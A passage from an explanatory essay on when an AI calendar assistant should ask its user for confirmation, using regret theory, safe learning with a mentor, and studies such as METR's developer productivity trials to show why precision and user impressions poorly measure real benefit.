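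This guarantee is far better than the others, but it needs much stronger assumptions. It assumes that a wrong offer does no harm, that the user always recognizes and accepts a good one, and that her goal doesn't change during the task. The limit also applies to each new goal separately. A shortcut to a folder may fit these assumptions, but a wrong calendar entry that wastes 10 minutes doesn't. Fern and colleagues thought that an assistant could also ask questions within their framework, but they didn't test this.

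### How fast the losses grow

The difference between free and paid information shows up in the growth of regret. Suppose the assistant faces T decisions and asks n questions at the start, each costing c. Its estimate of how often it is right will be off by about 1/√n, as with any random sample. If an error of that size makes each later decision worse by a similar amount, the total loss is about

cn + T/√n

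More questions raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, c − T/(2n^(3/2)), is zero, which gives

n = (T/2c)^(2/3)

With c = 1, the assistant should ask 63 questions in 1,000 decisions and about 6,300 in a million. The share of decisions on which it asks falls from 6.3% to 0.63%, but the number of questions keeps rising with the number of decisions. The total loss is 189 for 1,000 decisions and about 18,900 for a million, growing in proportion to T^(2/3). If each question adds eight times as much loss, the assistant should ask a quarter as many, and the total loss doubles.

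Losses grow more slowly when acting reveals the outcome, because observing it adds no separate loss. Suppose two options differ by Δ per decision. The assistant needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better and loses at most Δ on each, for a total of about 1/Δ. If it instead picks one option blindly and keeps it for all T decisions, it loses at most ΔT. The hardest case is when these two losses are equal, which happens at Δ = 1/√T and gives a loss of about √T.

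Research on partial monitoring, a general theory of learning from incomplete feedback, sorts problems with a finite number of options and outcomes into four classes. Grant and Leslie give these worst-case rates:

| Class | How the assistant can learn | Regret grows like | Regret in a million decisions, compared with a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | It has nothing to learn | Constant | The same |
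| Easy | From options that may themselves be the best choice | √T | 32 times |
| Hard | Only from options that are never the best choice, such as paying just to look | T^(2/3) | 100 times |
| Hopeless | It can't | T | 1,000 times |

The invented assistant belongs in the easy class as long as a question takes half a minute, even if the user never reacts to entries, because asking is then sometimes the best choice anyway. Near the 95% threshold, where the assistant has to choose between acting and asking, asking takes on average only 0.2 minutes longer than acting if 97% of suggestions are correct, and 0.1 minutes longer if 96% are.

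If a question takes longer than 1 minute 40 seconds, asking is never the best choice, so the assistant has to choose between acting and waiting. If the user doesn't react to entries, the assistant can find out which is better only by spending time on questions it wouldn't otherwise ask, which puts this case in the hard class.

The rates in the table are for the worst case, in which the two best options may be almost equally good. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives one method, for bandit problems where each observation adds to the loss, that works in both the worst case and easier ones. If an opponent can choose the outcomes, the method's regret grows like c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If outcomes are random and one option is clearly better than the rest, regret grows only like log T, which doubles when the number of decisions T rises from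 a thousand to a million. But this regret is also divided by the square of the difference between the two best options, so it can be large if they are close.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

All these results treat a mistake as a loss that later successes can make up for. An assistant that deletes the only copy of a file can't learn from its mistake in the same way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a program that must avoid irreparable harm. At each step, the program can act by itself or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the program's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the difference between the mentor's overall chance and the program's.

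They first prove that the problem has no general solution. If the program asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows, which means that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the program asks about 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the program's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

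Plaut and colleagues then prove that the program can succeed under certain conditions:

- The mentor's way of acting doesn't change.
- What she does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, using her action for x′ in x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant.
- The program knows a set of policies that includes hers, and the set is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. For some sets, the situations must also be random enough that an opponent can't pick them exactly.

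Their program asks the mentor for help at random moments and uses the answers to lower the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever it is considering an action that it has never seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Under the conditions above, both its regret and the share of decisions in which it asks approach zero.

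But they may do so very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the limit for a million decisions is 100,000 questions if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. When n is 10, the limit on the regret is also too weak to guarantee anything unless the constants are small. The theorem shows that a program can become both safe and independent in the long run, but a real assistant might have to ask about most of its irreversible actions for as long as anyone uses it.

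The program is also only as safe as its mentor. If Ana lets an assistant cancel flights but would approve the wrong cancellation without reading it, asking her first won't prevent the mistake.

### Choosing when to ask people

Psychologists and designers faced a practical version of this problem before language models. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people at various times of day to report what they need, intend or feel. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2008) note that such studies often take so much time and commitment that participants drop out or stop complying. They tried to improve compliance by showing participants charts of their own data.

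BusyBody, the program that asked its users how interruptible they were, at first did so at random times. *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2007) extended it to keep learning over a long period and to weigh the burden of asking for each new label against the label's long-term benefit. Their *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (2008) compares several ways of choosing when to ask, from picking random times to weighing burden against benefit in this way.

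Asking when the program is most uncertain is simpler, but uncertainty is a poor guide to how much an answer will help in the long run. The calendar assistant may be completely unsure about a kind of message that arrives once a year and fairly sure about one that arrives every day. An answer about the daily kind could improve hundreds of decisions. Audit questions are still the simplest way to measure precision.

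These studies also suggest a problem with asking everything at the start. Early answers are in theory worth more because they can improve more decisions, but a new user who gets 100 questions in her first week may stop using the assistant, leaving no later decisions to improve. The designers could spread the questions over several months, but the assistant would then act on a worse estimate in the meantime.

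### Unreliable answers

Most of these models assume that the program gets accurate feedback whenever it checks, and Parisi and colleagues require this explicitly. But a real user may click "yes" out of habit, like the one described earlier who approves 97% of correct suggestions and 86% of wrong ones.

Suppose that only 90% of the sure-looking suggestions are correct. This user approves 97% of the correct ones and 86% of the wrong ones, so she approves 0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 86% = 95.9% overall. An assistant that treats every approval as a correct guess concludes that its accuracy is above the 95% threshold and stops asking. Asking her more questions would only make it more certain of the wrong figure.

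If the designers know both approval rates, they can correct for them. But she would approve 96.7% of the suggestions if 97% were correct, so the assistant has to detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points instead of seven. This takes dozens of times as many questions, and her habits may well change before she has answered them.

Raman and colleagues' result covers noisy labels, but it measures success against those same labels. If a user leaves unwanted entries in place because deleting them is too much trouble, an assistant can keep adding more like them and still have low measured regret.

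### Changing wishes

The advice to ask first and then stop depends on the user's wishes staying the same. Grant and Leslie, for example, assume in their model that the relation between an item's features and its true class never changes. An assistant that has stopped asking won't notice a change like Ana's move to a shared family calendar.

Bandit methods that assume an opponent chooses the outcomes allow for change, but their guarantees are weaker than they seem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi define regret by comparing the program with the best single option for the whole period. Suppose Ana wants the first 500 of 1,000 entries and none of the rest. The best single option is to ask every time, which saves her 500 minutes. An assistant that does this has zero regret, although one that adapted when her wants changed would save her 1,000 minutes.

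To follow such changes, the assistant has to keep learning. Suppose the user's wishes change after every 1,000 decisions, and the assistant notices each change at once and starts again with 63 questions, each of which adds 1 to its loss. Over a million decisions, its total loss is 189,000, ten times as much as if her wishes had stayed the same. It also keeps asking in 6.3% of decisions, however long she has been using it.

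## Whether the assistance helps at all

Even if the designers had a perfect record of which suggestions were correct, they couldn't tell whether Ana is better off with the assistant. That depends on its *net benefit*, which is how much it helps her compared with having no assistant, minus the time she loses to questions, mistakes and checking.

### What precision leaves out

An assistant can raise its precision and become less useful. If the invented assistant dropped its 200 doubtful suggestions, its precision would rise from 89.6% to 97%, but the user would lose the 140 minutes she saves when it asks about them. If it suggested only 100 flight confirmations and 99 were correct, its precision would be 99%, but it would save her only 188 minutes, compared with 1,452 under the best policy described earlier.

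The entry might also have appeared without the assistant. The example assumes that a correct entry saves the user 2 minutes because she would otherwise type it herself. Suppose that software from her airline and her dentist would have added 656 of the 776 correct sure-looking entries if the assistant hadn't. Then only the other 120 entries save her time, a total of 240 minutes, and the 24 wrong entries waste the same amount. The assistant's net benefit for this group is therefore zero, even though 97% of the entries are correct.

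In other cases, nobody would have made the entry without the assistant. The entry is worth far more to Ana than 2 minutes if she would have forgotten the dentist and paid for a missed appointment, but less if she would have left a friend's birthday off the calendar because she didn't think it was worth typing. The research institute Epoch AI similarly points out that some code would have been too expensive to write without AI, so the time it would have taken overstates the gain.

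METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project.

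To calculate net benefit, the designers need to know what would have happened without the assistant, and a label doesn't record that. Ana can say whether she wanted the dinner on her calendar, but she can only guess whether she would have remembered it anyway.

### Three cases with the same answers

Suppose that every right entry really does save 2 minutes. The assistant acts on its sure-looking suggestions and asks about the doubtful ones. Here are the minutes it saves if 97%, 83.3% or 80% of the sure-looking suggestions are correct:

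| Sure-looking suggestions correct | Saved by acting on them | Saved by asking about the doubtful ones | Total | Answers the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1,312 | 140 | 1,452 | 120 yes, 80 no |
| 83.3% | 0 | 140 | 140 | 120 yes, 80 no |
| 80% | −320 | 140 | −180 | 120 yes, 80 no |

Because of selective labelling, the answers are the same in all three cases, so the assistant can't tell from them whether it has saved the user 24 hours or wasted three hours.

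A hundred audit questions about the sure-looking group would easily distinguish 97% from 80%, but the designers would still have to convert the percentage into minutes. If 97% of the entries are correct, acting on them helps only if a right entry saves more than 19 seconds on average (240 wasted minutes divided by 776 right entries). How much time a right entry saves depends on what the user would have done without it.

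### Asking users whether it helps

The designers could ask Ana now and then whether the assistant is useful. This takes little of her time, but her impression may be a poor measure of how well the assistant performs.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to rely less on a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

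In one of the experiments, the model used the fifth conversation to argue against a right answer that the participant was very sure of. The table shows how often it changed the minds of the 203 students who took part in conversations:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

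With feedback, the students trusted the reliable model much more than the unreliable one. Without it, they trusted the unreliable model 10 points more, though that gap could be due to chance. In two earlier experiments, where participants were unsure about the fifth question, the model succeeded after four wrong answers 61% of the time with feedback and 89% without.

Even without feedback, the students accepted 81% of the model's true claims and 48% of its false ones in the first four conversations. But rejecting false claims didn't make them more careful later. Across the experiments, trust in the model started high and fell only when people had evidence that it was wrong.

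Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard and told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Ana knows more about her own dinner plans than most people know about physics, so she should be better at spotting a wrong entry if she sees it. She is less likely to learn what a wrong entry led to. If she turns down an invitation because a wrong entry made her evening look full, she may never find out that the evening was free.

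People can also misjudge help when they can see the results of their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

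| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

Experts in economics had predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. They did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for its output and reviewing it.

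The slowdown may not apply to other programmers or newer tools. The programmers in the study were experts on mature projects, and the help could plausibly have added anywhere from 2% to 39% to their time. They also requested the help, whereas the calendar assistant offers it unprompted. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the estimated and measured effects is a strong reason not to rely on impressions alone.

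### Counting use and output

A company can also count how many people use its assistant and how many suggestions they accept. These figures suffer from self-selection because people decide whether and when to use the assistant. People with many appointments are probably more likely to turn on a calendar assistant. If the company compared them with people who left it off, it might wrongly conclude that the assistant makes people spend more time on their calendars.

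Self-selection can also make an assistant look more helpful than it is. Suppose 100 people try one for a month. It saves 60 of them 20 minutes each and wastes 30 minutes for each of the other 40, so its average net benefit is zero. If those 40 then turn it off, the company could truthfully report that all its remaining users save time, but a new user should expect to gain nothing on average in the first month.

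Usage figures aren't an independent check on people's impressions either. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a study of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which found that how productive people felt was most closely related to the share of suggestions they accepted. If people accept suggestions too readily, both measures can rise without any benefit.

Counting output can also mislead, because people can produce more without achieving more. In METR's trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work, even though they took longer to finish. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who used records from over 700 software companies. After these companies introduced AI agents, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the speed at which they completed tasks did not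 detectably change. The time between submitting a change and merging it into the product rose by 49%, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%.

An assistant may save its user time partly by taking up her colleagues' time. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. A calendar entry can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If the assistant wrongly blocks out Ana's Friday evening, a colleague may have to rearrange a meeting, and a measure of how much time Ana saved won't include the time her colleague lost.

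### Withholding help at random

The most direct way to find out what would happen without help is to withhold it some of the time. Each time the calendar assistant has a suggestion that looks sure to be right, it chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to add the entry or do nothing. The designers then compare how much time Ana spends on each appointment in the two groups, including time lost to missed appointments and double bookings.

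The two groups differ only in the help and by chance, so the average difference between them estimates the effect of helping. This estimate includes effects that Ana couldn't report, such as the appointments she would have forgotten and the wrong entries she never noticed. It also accounts for entries that would have appeared anyway. Asking Ana questions can establish what she wanted but can't measure these effects.

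The price is the help that she doesn't get. If 97% of the sure-looking suggestions are correct, each one the assistant withholds loses her 1.64 minutes on average. Suppose that the time she spends on an appointment has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. To have four chances in five of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of suggestions needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 1.64² ≈ 580

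The assistant would have to withhold about 580 entries, which would lose the user almost 16 hours. The trial also needs 1,160 suggestions in total, more than the 800 that this assistant makes, so the designers would have to combine data from several users. If only 80% of the suggestions were correct, withholding one would save the user time, but only 0.4 minutes on average. To detect an effect that small, the trial would need 9,800 suggestions in each group.

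Withholding help from someone who relies on it can also give a misleading answer. If Ana has stopped checking her email for appointments, she will miss the dentist whenever the coin comes up tails. That shows how much she suffers when she loses help she counts on, not how well she would have managed if she had never had the assistant. The designers could instead give the assistant to a random half of new users, but they would need many more people because users differ so much from each other.

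METR repeated its trial from August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but had trouble withholding AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the new data unreliable because more programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR (2026) also found that 30% to 50% of the participants had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another never completed a task that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

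Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new participants, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that stayed out of the trial were those that AI was likely to help most. As an assistant becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

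One way around this is to give everyone an assistant but vary which one they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows that the newer model helped more on this task, but not how people would have done without either model. The design would also be hard to copy for a calendar assistant, because researchers can't make everyone want the same dinner on their calendar the way they can give everyone the same program to improve.

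Ana also can't simply rely on trials with other people. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews trials in which AI made programmers 55.8% faster on a small assigned task, increased the number of completed tasks by about 26% across three firms, and slowed down the experts in METR's first trial. The review concludes that whether AI helps, and by how much, depends on the person's expertise, how new the task is to them and how mature the project is.

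### A study where the researchers knew the truth

In a laboratory, researchers can decide in advance which events matter, so they can judge whether help was useful without asking the user. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people supervised four simulated delivery drones. They watched 24 changing numbers for about 17 seconds at a time and had to click any number that became critical. The researchers had scripted every problem, so they knew which clicks were right, but they gave participants no scores or feedback.

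Before each scene, a briefing told participants about either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. During the scene, a voice assistant warned them about problems but didn't have time to describe them all. One version described each problem in full, in the order they occurred, until it ran out of time. The other estimated what the participant already knew. If she was expecting trouble with drone 3, it might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to warn her about something else.

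| Problems covered by the briefing | Caught with full alerts | Caught with adapted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Both kinds of scene | 78.5% | 85.8% |

The adapted alerts raised the share of problems people caught by 7.3 percentage points overall. The gain was 11.5 points when people had little information beforehand. When they already knew about most of the problems, it was only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

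Precision wouldn't have revealed any of this, because both versions warned only about real problems. They differed in how much new information they gave people. About a quarter of the full alerts concerned a problem that the participant had already dealt with. When the adaptive version described a problem in full, the participant had already dealt with it only 6% of the time.

People's impressions were a more reliable guide here than in the experiments on trust. Those with the adaptive assistant rated it helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the version that gave full alerts, so the ratings favoured the better assistant even without feedback. But a designer who saw only the 83.8% rating might have been satisfied with the full-alert version, although 30% of the problems came up without being mentioned in the briefing or an alert.

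The study had no group without an assistant, so it can't show how much either version helped compared with having none. Its method is also hard to apply to an assistant that infers intent, because researchers can't script what Ana wants.

### Large effects and users who leave

Someone who finds an assistant obviously useful may think measurement is unnecessary. If AI finishes in 2 hours what would otherwise take 20, a programmer doesn't need a trial to know it helps. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence.

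This is a good argument when the effect is large. Suppose a programmer believes that AI cuts the time her tasks take by two thirds. Even if she overestimates the saving by 40 percentage points, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, AI still saves her about 27% of the time, so she is right that it helps.

Large effects can be visible without a trial, even if their size is uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but other things also changed, and a comparison over time can't fully separate their effects from that of AI's help.

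The calendar assistant's effect is much smaller, and Ana could easily fail to notice whether it saves or wastes her time. If it makes its 1,000 suggestions over six months, acting on the sure-looking ones saves 1,312 minutes, or about 7 minutes a day. If only 80% of the sure-looking ones are correct, it wastes less than 2 minutes a day.

Optimists can also point out that people stop using tools that don't help them. This gives companies a strong reason to fix obvious failures, and the programmers who refused to work without AI probably had good reason to think it helped them. But many participants in METR's first trial went on using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have been better off despite the extra time. But they also thought it made them faster, so they didn't knowingly give up speed for comfort.

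Users also tend to judge an assistant as a whole. Ana might keep hers because it handles flights very well, even if it wastes her time with invitations from friends. She would probably turn it off if it made her miss a flight in the first week, but might keep it for years if it wasted 2 minutes a day.
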